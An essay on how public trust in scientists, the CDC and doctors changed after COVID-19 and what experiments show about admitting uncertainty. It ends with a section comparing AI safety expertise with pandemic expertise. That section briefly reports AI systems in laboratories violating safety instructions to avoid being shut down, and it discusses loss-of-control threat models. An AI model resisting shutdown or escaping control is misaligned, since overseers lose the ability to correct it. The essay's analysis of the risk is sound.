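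The drop for doctors looks much worse, partly because Perlis and colleagues counted only people who chose the top answer, "a lot" of trust. Anyone who moved from "a lot" to "some" counts as a loss, so not all of the other 60 per cent distrusted doctors. The survey also used volunteers from internet panels, not a random sample. But other polling suggests that much of the fall was real. Gallup found that the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly fell from 77 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. People were more positive about their own doctors. In May 2026, 84 per cent told KFF (2026) that they had a doctor or other provider they trusted to answer questions about their health, compared with 81 per cent in 2023.

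The CDC may have first lost trust before February 2022, when the Harvard series begins. Taken alone, that series seems to show that the agency came through the pandemic well and lost trust only afterwards. In Gallup's polls, the share of people rating the CDC's work "excellent" or "good" fell from 64 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in 2021. It later fell by nine points in the year to September 2025, to a record low of no more than 31 per cent, according to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). Trust in the federal government as a whole, by contrast, rose by ten points in the year to spring 2025, to 33 per cent, according to a poll cited by Government Executive (2025).

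### Republicans fell first, then Democrats

Most of the lasting fall in confidence in scientists was among Republicans. The figures below are from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Confidence in scientists | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2025 |
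|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, at least a fair amount | 82% | 85% | 77% | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Republicans, a great deal | 27% | 27% | 22% | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Democrats, a great deal | 43% | 52% | 55% | 43% | 37% | 44% |

Between 86 and 91 per cent of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in every survey. The share with strong confidence rose in 2020 and then returned to its pre-pandemic level. The share of Republicans with strong confidence halved and has not recovered.

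Trust in the CDC fell later and further among Democrats. In the Harvard series, the share of Democrats who trusted its recommendations fell from 92 per cent in spring 2025 to 34 per cent a year later. The share fell from 77 to 47 per cent among independents and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 per cent. But when KFF asked about vaccines, Republican trust in the agency fell from about 51 per cent in April 2025 to 43 per cent in January 2026. That drop is close to the margin of error for the number of Republicans surveyed, and a person can trust an agency's general advice more than its advice on vaccines.

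In 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, most of whom had answered in late 2022 and 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Even after the fall in American trust, Americans trusted scientists more than people in most other countries did. Right-wing people trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries, but in many countries politics made little difference, and in some, left-wing people trusted them less. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether trust had fallen in the countries surveyed.

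### Explanations with experiments or panels behind them

Between April 2020 and December 2021, Americans also lost confidence in groups that had nothing to do with virology. In Pew's surveys, confidence in school principals fell from 83 to 65 per cent, in police officers from 78 to 69, and in the military from 83 to 74. Confidence in scientists fell by ten points, but because it fell for these other groups too, scientists' mistakes are unlikely to explain all of that decline.

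Partisan cues have good experimental support as an explanation. In 2022 Alexandra Flores and colleagues reported an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and Britain, in which people judged pandemic policies attributed to different supporters. People liked a policy less if it came from politicians they opposed, and the two sides disagreed less when experts or a coalition of both parties proposed it. The experiment measured support for policies over a few minutes, not trust in scientists over several years.

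Republican trust fell eight points between April and November 2020 and fourteen points over the following year, mostly under Biden. This timing suggests that Trump's quarrels with his own health officials were not the main cause. Republicans may instead have been reacting to Biden, whom they opposed and whose officials now spoke for the science.

The best evidence that officials lost public trust by breaking their own rules comes from Britain. On 22 May 2020, newspapers reported that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had driven his family from London to Durham during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright had been repeatedly surveying a large group of adults, and their analysis included about 40,000 of them. Over the following days, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell in England, but fell much less in Scotland and Wales, which had their own governments.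 The comparison with Scotland and Wales makes this much stronger evidence than a drop in confidence that merely coincided with the news. But the participants were volunteers, and they were asked about the government, not about scientists. Nobody has shown a similar effect on trust in scientists, though Neil Ferguson had left SAGE earlier that month after breaking the rules.

False claims can also change minds. Sahil Loomba and colleagues randomly showed people in Britain and the United States either false or accurate posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The share who said they would definitely be vaccinated fell by about six percentage points more among those who saw the false posts. In everyday life, people may scroll past such posts or never see them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that posts flagged as false by fact-checkers reduced vaccination on Facebook far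 less than unflagged stories, which far more people had seen. The unflagged stories were often true but misleading, such as a report that a healthy doctor had died soon after his injection.

Misinformation explains the recent fall in trust in the CDC less well. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told KFF that measles vaccines have been proven to cause autism hardly changed, going from 24 to 26 per cent. The share who believed that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus itself rose from 20 to 27 per cent, but most of that rise came before 2025. Trust fell most among Democrats, who are less likely than Republicans to believe such claims.

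Research on vaccine mandates mostly measures vaccination, and its findings conflict. Rains and Richards compared American states in 2024 and found that mandates had not raised COVID-19 vaccination. States with mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned such requirements, as one would expect if compulsion had caused resentment. In France and Italy, Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer found that requiring a certificate to enter cafés and other venues had raised vaccination. A policy could raise uptake at first and reduce goodwill later, but neither study measured trust directly.

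### Explanations that rest mostly on timing

Pew did not ask its question between November 2020 and December 2021. In those thirteen months, the presidency changed hands, officials overstated how well vaccines prevented transmission, the CDC lifted and then reinstated its mask guidance for vaccinated people, and Biden announced vaccine mandates for large employers. Republican confidence fell by fourteen points over the period. The Pew series cannot show which of these events caused the fall or in what order they contributed.

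People say that changing advice made them less trusting. *Science communication and public trust in science* reports that nearly three quarters of Americans surveyed early in the pandemic said they had received conflicting information, though they blamed politicians more often than health experts. In February 2022, Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues asked 4,208 adults why they trusted or distrusted health agencies. Those with less trust mainly said that recommendations were inconsistent and politically influenced. But people can misjudge their own reasons, and someone who dislikes an agency for political reasons may remember its reversals better. Democrats heard the same reversals on masks, and about nine in ten kept their confidence in scientists, so reversals may have mattered mostly to people who already had a reason to doubt the speaker.

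It is also hard to tell from polls whether overstated certainty reduced trust. The timing of the vaccine claims fits, but so does the timing of other events in 2021. Experiments on how people react when experts admit uncertainty provide better evidence.

The evidence that the 2025 change of leadership reduced trust also comes from timing, but the timing is much clearer. In the Harvard series, trust in the CDC stayed between 74 and 78 per cent for three years, then fell by 27 points in one year. During that year Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines whom Trump had made health secretary, was changing vaccine policy. People's stated concerns also support this explanation. Sixty-eight per cent said leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations, and 61 per cent said cuts had gone too far. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases for which it recommends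 routine childhood vaccination, which Kennedy predicted would "rebuild trust in public health". Of the people who had heard about the change, 53 per cent told KFF it made them trust health agencies less, and 14 per cent said it made them trust the agencies more.

Kennedy's supporters can fairly say that the CDC had lost the trust of many Republicans before he arrived, and that Democrats tend to rate agencies lower when a Republican is president. Gallup has recorded similar swings after earlier elections. But Democrats rated every agency in its survey lower in 2025 than in 2019, when Trump was also president, so the president's party explains only part of the fall. In Pew's surveys, trust in scientists hardly changed between October 2024 and October 2025, which suggests that people were reacting to the CDC and its leaders, not to science in general.

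### What happened to vaccination

Vaccination of American children has fallen since the pandemic. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2 per cent of kindergartners had received their measles, mumps and rubella doses. By 2025–26 this had fallen to 92.4 per cent, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that the share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent in the last year. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the growth comes entirely from parents with religious or personal objections.

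The 2.8-point fall in coverage raised the share of children without the vaccine by more than half, from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent. One measles case infects 12 to 18 people when nobody is immune, so an outbreak dies down only if more than 92 per cent (1 − 1/12) to 94 per cent (1 − 1/18) of people are immune. Two doses protect about 97 per cent of those who get them, so stopping an outbreak takes coverage of roughly 95 to 97 per cent. In 2025–26, coverage was above 95 per cent in only 11 states.

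By 14 August 2026 the CDC had counted 2,566 measles cases, more than in all of 2025 (HealthDay, *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows*, 2026). A month later there were more than 3,000, and Pennsylvania had reported three deaths (The Straits Times, *Trust in measles vaccines falls in US, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, 2026). In November the Pan American Health Organization announced that the United States had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000.

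Lost trust explains only some of the fall in MMR coverage. Most of the fall came in the first two school years of the pandemic, when families were also missing routine appointments, and well before trust in the CDC collapsed in 2025. Doubts about vaccines also predate the pandemic. In 2001, 94 per cent of Americans told Gallup that childhood vaccination was extremely or very important, but by 2024 only 69 per cent did. The pandemic did not push every measure down. In the Harvard polls, the share calling childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54 per cent in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2022, then fell to 57 per cent in 2026. Support for vaccination may also be recovering as measles spreads. Gallup's October 2026 poll found 47 per cent calling childhood vaccination extremely important, up from 40 per cent two years earlier (WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup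 finds* (2026)).

For COVID-19 vaccines the link with trust is stronger, though still only a correlation. Perlis and colleagues found that people who trusted doctors and hospitals more were much more likely to have been vaccinated. Jacob Wallace and colleagues studied deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio. Excess death rates among Republicans and Democrats were similar until all adults could get the vaccine, after which the rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, and party members differ in other ways, but the gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

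### Why more trust is not always better

People who trust experts less can be better off, so a higher score in these polls isn't always an improvement. Suppose a health agency makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. Someone who believes all of them has 80 true beliefs and 20 false ones. Someone more careful believes 70 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. A poll would show the second person as less trusting, but she is better off if a false belief harms her more than two thirds as much as a true one helps her. False beliefs about a drug like hydroxychloroquine, or about whether vaccinated people carry the virus, often do that much harm.

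The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting only people who deserve it. According to *Science communication and public trust in science*, such people must be competent, honest and working in the public interest. In the 68-country survey, 78 per cent of people thought scientists were qualified, but only 57 per cent thought most were honest, and 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views.

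*Enhanced Epistemic Trust and The Value-Free Ideal as a Social Indicator* (Branch, 2022) uses a distinction between basic and enhanced trust drawn by the philosophers Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus. Basic trust is relying on scientists because they are reliable and honest. Enhanced trust also requires that when scientists must choose which error to risk, they choose as the public would want. A parent who feared lost schooling more than infection could have had basic trust in an epidemiologist but no reason for enhanced trust. Branch thinks people notice when scientists say nothing about such choices, and use that silence to decide whom to trust. She may be right, but her argument is philosophical and she did not test it on the public.

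Distrust can be justified. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in 399 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. It told them they were being treated but gave them vitamins and aspirin, even after penicillin was known to work. More than 100 died. Before the pandemic, Black Americans had less confidence in scientists than white Americans. That gap has largely closed, but Kennedy and Kikuchi attribute this to a fall in confidence among white Republicans, from 85 per cent in April 2020 to 64 per cent in October 2025. Judging progress by equal trust would wrongly count that fall as an improvement.

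Some recent polls come closer to measuring whether trust is well placed, because they ask about a particular claim. In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim because studies have not ruled out a link. Large studies covering millions of children have found no link. No study can rule out every possible effect, so by the same standard the agency could not call any medicine safe. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, continued to say that studies had found no credible link.

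In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,904 adults whether the pediatricians' or the CDC's statement on vaccines and autism was closer to their own view. Fifty-five per cent chose the pediatricians', 18 per cent chose the CDC's and 27 per cent were not sure which to believe, according to International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026). In an Axios/Ipsos poll that March, 35 per cent had more confidence in guidelines from the pediatricians' academy than in the CDC's, and 8 per cent had more confidence in the CDC's (CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026)). On vaccines and autism, people who stopped deferring to the CDC and listened to the pediatricians moved towards the better evidence.

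## What experiments show about admitting uncertainty to the public

Many officials believe that people will stop trusting them if they admit to being unsure. The belief is reasonable enough, and the US National Academies has written that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". Since 2020, researchers have tested the officials' belief in experiments, several of them about COVID-19.

Uncertainty can mean that officials don't know a number exactly, that experts disagree, or that a claim may change later. Most experiments deal with uncertain numbers. The fewest deal with claims that later change, although many people who lost trust during the pandemic blamed changing advice.

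### Uncertainty about a number

The best-known evidence comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty about it and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

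The team ran three more online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, and pooled the results. During the first wave of the pandemic, between March and May 2020, most of the same researchers repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Everyone read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and another saw a vague sentence like the one in the earlier experiments.

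The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Change in trust compared with the figure alone | Range added | Vague sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| In the number, four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| In the number, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| In the source, four online experiments | −0.03, could be zero | −0.21 |
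| In the source, 12 countries | No clear effect | −0.09 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.15 standard deviations means that 56 per cent of people who saw no range trusted the number more than the average person who saw one. For the vague sentence in the first experiments, the share is 71 per cent. It is sensible to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. Officials mostly fear that the public will lose trust in them, and ranges had almost no effect on that trust.

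Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range gives some precision, so readers are less likely to take it as a sign of incompetence. But when they reported that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", without a central figure, people trusted the number less. Adding the same range to the central figure of 116,000 made no detectable difference to trust. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust either, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty, so an official who says "an estimated 17 per cent" has not really told the public that the figure is uncertain.

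The researchers also tested a politically contested number, net migration from the EU. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less to begin with, but they reacted to the range much as everyone else did. In October 2019 the team tested a range on the live BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 who answered questions noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before. These readers already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not apply to people who don't.

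However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted scientists less when a projection of COVID-19 deaths was given as a range. In their own second experiment, with 2,309 British adults, a range around current or projected deaths had no significant effect on trust. None of their messages increased trust either.

Small average effects can also hide strong reactions in some people. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in some earlier studies, 25 to 49 per cent of people took numerical ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, the less educated women found a confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less, while the more educated women wanted patients to see it.

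### Known drawbacks and normal uncertainty

Admitting that a vaccine has drawbacks is different from admitting that you don't know how well it works. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effect of disclosing drawbacks in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some people read vague reassurance about a hypothetical vaccine, such as that it was "sufficiently effective", while others read specific facts, either favourable or unfavourable. The unfavourable facts made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities.

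Vague reassurance did not increase vaccine acceptance either, so it is unlikely to help an official who needs people to get vaccinated this month. It also lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by openness is based on reasons, so officials can still answer it. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test whether hesitant people later changed their minds.

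Openness may work best with sceptics. According to The Communication Initiative, 2,928 British adults in April 2021 read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the NHS website, or a more balanced one. On average, people trusted the two messages about equally, but those with neutral or negative views of vaccines trusted the balanced one more. A German survey, *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* (2020), similarly found that messages expressing uncertainty seemed especially good at motivating people who doubted the government's measures.

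Officials could also tell people that uncertainty is normal with a new disease. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues (2021) gave 1,497 American adults one of five messages in May and June 2020. The first contained basic facts about the disease. The second added what scientists did not know. The other three included all of this and added a statement that such uncertainty was to be expected, an expression of hope, or an appeal to concern for others.

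People who read about the uncertainty worried more and thought themselves more likely to catch the virus, but they were no less willing to take precautions. Those who also read that uncertainty was normal did not worry significantly more than people who read only the basic facts. Han and colleagues conclude that this reassurance reduced worry, but their evidence is weak because the reassured group did not worry significantly less than people who read about the uncertainty without the reassurance, the most important comparison. Their earlier experiment on a hypothetical pandemic had found no benefit. They also did not measure trust, so their study cannot show whether calling uncertainty normal protects it.

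### Disagreement among experts

People react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, according to the research reviews summarised by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. A listener can plan around one team's estimate that a vaccine is 50 to 70 per cent effective, but if two professors disagree about whether it works at all, the listener has to decide which of them to believe.

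This gives some support to Jonathan Van-Tam's view that SAGE should give ministers a single consensus position. But a consensus is weak evidence if scientists reach it by keeping quiet, and people who later discover the hidden disagreement may feel misled. Some disagreements can be expressed as a range, as when the British government began publishing R as a range based on several groups' models in May 2020. This doesn't work for disagreements about values, such as whether to close schools. The studies described here also did not test whether people accept a range more readily than open disagreement.

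*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Criticism of COVID-19 science from Democratic politicians reduced trust more than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to defend the science.

### Claims that later change

To test whether admitting uncertainty has later benefits, researchers have to show people a claim and then a correction. Stedtnitz and colleagues call evidence from such tests "very scarce".

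*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment run in November 2020 with 328 British adults. Half imagined a government representative saying "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective". The other half imagined being told that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

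At first, people trusted the representative equally whether they had heard the uncertain or the confident version. After the correction, trust fell in both groups, but it was 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell more. Admitting uncertainty helped even though the corrected figure, 40 per cent, was outside the range the representative had given.

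The two announcements differed in several ways, however. The confident one promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one said "hopefully", so the researchers can't tell whether the range, the explanation or the softer promise protected trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues avoided this problem in December 2020 by giving 2,165 British adults the same figures for a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a confidence interval. When later results were worse but still within the interval, people who had seen the interval kept more of their confidence in the vaccine. The study measured belief in the vaccine and willingness to take it, but not trust in the officials.

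In *When evidence changes* (2024), an online experiment, Charlotte Dries and colleagues also found that when a health authority's finding was later overturned, people lost less trust in the authority if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but that reversals might cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science.

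These experiments agree, but they tested how people react to changed findings rather than changed instructions. None of the participants had stopped buying masks on official advice and then learned that they should wear one. Someone who has acted on the advice, or argued with a relative about it, might be much angrier than someone who reads that a reported figure has changed from 60 per cent to 40.

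### What surveys leave out

People in these studies mostly answered questions minutes after reading a single message, and the week in Batteux's experiment was imaginary. An effect measured this way may fade by the next day, or grow as people hear the same official month after month.

Several of the experiments took place during the pandemic, but participants did not have to rely on the messages for real decisions, such as whether to visit a sick parent or keep a child home from school. Most were paid members of online panels who read about a hypothetical vaccine or a single statistic.

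The experiments also left out opponents and the press. If a government says that between 10 and 34 per cent of infected people in their seventies need hospital care, one newspaper may report only the higher figure and a critic of lockdowns only the lower. A caveat that does little harm in a survey might do more harm when someone uses it to attack the speaker.

### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

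The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two separate scales for uncertainty. Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. The IPCC gives its terms fixed meanings:

- Very likely: 90 to 100 per cent
- Likely: 66 to 100 per cent
- About as likely as not: 33 to 66 per cent
- Unlikely: 0 to 33 per cent
- Very unlikely: 0 to 10 per cent

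Confidence, which runs from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is very high. In January 2020 an expert might have put the chance of a pandemic at 50 per cent too, but with low confidence, because one new study could have changed the estimate a great deal.

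The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science shows why admitting uncertainty is useful. It says that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5 degrees Celsius in the long run, with high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one. Readers can see that the evidence against warming of less than 2 degrees is stronger than the evidence against warming of more than 5.

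David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. The public may also react differently to the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales. Most of the experiments on ranges tested uncertainty about a number, not about the quality of the evidence behind it. In 2021 Claudia Schneider and colleagues found that people trusted a claim about a COVID-19 measure less when told that the evidence was of low quality. People should trust such a claim less, but the finding suggests that honest confidence labels reduce trust more than ranges do.

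### How Report 9 could have been presented

Critics have argued that the Imperial College modellers should have been more open about the uncertainty in Report 9, their paper of 16 March 2020. Its most quoted figure was about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. The paper called such inaction unlikely, and one of its tables gave totals from 410,000 to 550,000 for different values of R. But that range left out uncertainty about other inputs. For example, if the fatality rate had been half what the modellers assumed, deaths would have halved too. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues found that 19 of the model's 940 inputs mattered most, and that the uncertainty in the results could be up to three times the uncertainty in those inputs.

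In the IPCC's style, the main points might have read:

- It is very unlikely that people will carry on as normal as deaths rise.
- If they did, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain would die (high confidence).
- The total would be about 510,000 (low confidence).
- Slowing the virus without stopping it would overwhelm intensive care (high confidence).

The best objection is that ministers had only days to decide, and a "low confidence" label might have given them an excuse to wait. But the paper's case for strict measures did not depend on the figure of 510,000 deaths. The modellers projected that even the best of the milder strategies would need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain could provide, so the conclusion would have held even if their estimate had been badly wrong. Separate confidence labels would have made this clear. They would also have made it harder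 to claim later that the model had failed because 510,000 people did not die. Whitty suggested that SAGE should have marked its statements high or low confidence, which would have gone some way towards this.

### Peter Sandman's advice

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, was advising officials to admit uncertainty long before the pandemic. He defines risk as "hazard plus outrage", where hazard is how much harm something is likely to do and outrage is how upset people are about it. The communicator's job is to alarm people who are calm about a serious hazard, and to listen to and calm people who are upset about a small one. In a crisis, hazard and outrage are both high, and the job is to help frightened people cope.

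Sandman and his colleague Jody Lanard advise officials in a crisis not to over-reassure people, to say openly what they don't know, and to explain the dilemmas behind their decisions. They also advise officials to accept that fear is reasonable, give people something to do and apologise for mistakes. In late February 2020, Sandman and Lanard urged them to tell the public that a pandemic was probable and that everyone should prepare. They argued that people often overreact briefly to bad news and then adjust, so it is better if this happens early. Messonnier's briefing, in which she mentioned her call to the school superintendent, was close to what they wanted.

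Sandman's advice comes mostly from experience with real crises. Unlike the experiments, it covers angry people and long emergencies, but nobody randomly assigned officials to follow it. The experiments support his warning against overconfidence. They also suggest being specific, because saying only that "there is some uncertainty" did worse than giving a range.

He also advises officials who are unsure how bad things will get to err on the alarming side, arguing that people forgive them more easily for overestimating a disaster than for underestimating it. Batteux's and Stedtnitz's experiments tested only outcomes worse than predicted, so they can't show whether he is right. Health authorities faced accusations of scaremongering when the 2009 flu turned out mild, which is a reason to doubt his advice.

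## How AI safety expertise differs from pandemic expertise

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from criminals using AI for fraud and cyberattacks to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. AI safety researchers work in universities, charities, government institutes and the companies that build the systems.

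Like epidemiologists in early 2020, AI safety researchers make urgent claims based on uncertain evidence, and several people have made the comparison. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely read essay, mostly about jobs, by asking readers to think back to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to the virus.

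Soumya Swaminathan, the former WHO chief scientist who regretted not calling the virus airborne sooner, made the comparison more carefully at a meeting in Delhi the same month. She recalled reviewing a couple of hundred publications a day and making recommendations on the best evidence available that day, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). She thought AI might be in a similar situation. She said policy sometimes has to come before evidence, but must change when the evidence arrives.

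### Past cases

Nobody has records of humans losing control of AI, because it has never happened. Pandemic planners in January 2020, by contrast, had records of several flu pandemics and of SARS. The records sometimes misled them, as when British planners adapted their worst case from flu, but they did show that pandemics happen and roughly how often.

In a well-known 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment. Some have good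 records on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such records show skill at judging rare and extreme events.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

This gap matters for some measures and not others, because the rule for precautions sets a lower threshold for less burdensome measures. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 per cent for making companies report serious AI incidents and 2 per cent for halting AI development for some years. The median expert and the median superforecaster should then both support incident reports, but only the expert should support the halt.

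Narayanan and Kapoor would object that comparing a meaningless probability estimate with a threshold gives a meaningless answer. Someone who treats extinction as an almost unlimited loss could also use a tiny probability of it to justify any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Incident reporting qualifies because it would also help with fraud.

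The lack of past cases is a good reason to trust AI experts' probabilities less than an epidemiologist's, and an equally good reason to doubt confident claims that the risk is close to zero. The field's main survey of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists both sceptics as contributors, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

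### Speed of feedback

During the pandemic, experts often learned within weeks that they had been wrong, as the American disease modellers did in March 2020.

Forecasts about present AI systems can be tested almost as quickly as pandemic forecasts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median AI expert predicted that by the end of the year the best system would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, up from a record of 1.5 hours at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Like the disease modellers, the experts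 seem to have underestimated fast growth.

Researchers can also learn about present systems from the AI incidents of 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) followed a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It says that misuse has grown sharply, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, those incidents are evidence of how carefully companies apply known precautions, but they don't show whether the same precautions would work on much more capable systems.

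Incidents provide much less evidence about extreme outcomes. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, loss of control would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use this ability harmfully, and have enough access to do damage. An incident usually shows one or two of these conditions in a limited form. For example, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

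Suppose researchers have a 90 per cent chance of seeing such behaviour if advanced AI will eventually escape control, and a 60 per cent chance if it won't, because badly trained systems misbehave too. Seeing it then multiplies the odds of escape by 1.5. Someone who put the probability of escape at 3 per cent should raise it to about 4.4 per cent, and someone who put it at 0.38 per cent should raise it to about 0.57 per cent, so they still disagree almost as much as before. The lack of a catastrophe so far is no more informative, since most people who fear one expect it from future systems.

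### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the choice this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with measures that do not work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks of AI.

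The United Nations panel says that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. The panel leaves out the risks of acting early, which the American swine flu programme of 1976 illustrates.

The delay can be considerable. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems at the end of a year-long research project can handle tasks three to eight times as long as at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* itself went out of date this way. It came out in February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025, and put the tasks that AI agents could reliably complete at about half an hour. By May, METR's figure was six times that, although the two measures may not be identical.

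In early 2020, officials waited for evidence that they were often not looking for. AI companies and governments collect few incident reports, so they could make the same mistake.

In March 2020, experts knew roughly what evidence would settle the main questions about COVID-19. Wider testing and antibody surveys would show how far the virus had spread and what share of infected people died. Nobody has named an observation, short of the disaster itself, that would make most AI experts agree about the risk of losing control of AI.

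The other difference, which makes AI easier to manage, is that a company has to decide to train and release each new system, whereas a virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should. A company can therefore say in advance which test results would make it hold a system back or add safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing AI risks. Britain's first pandemic plan also depended on an early signal, which monitoring failed to give. The companies' plans would fail in the same way if their tests missed a danger.

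### Agreed methods

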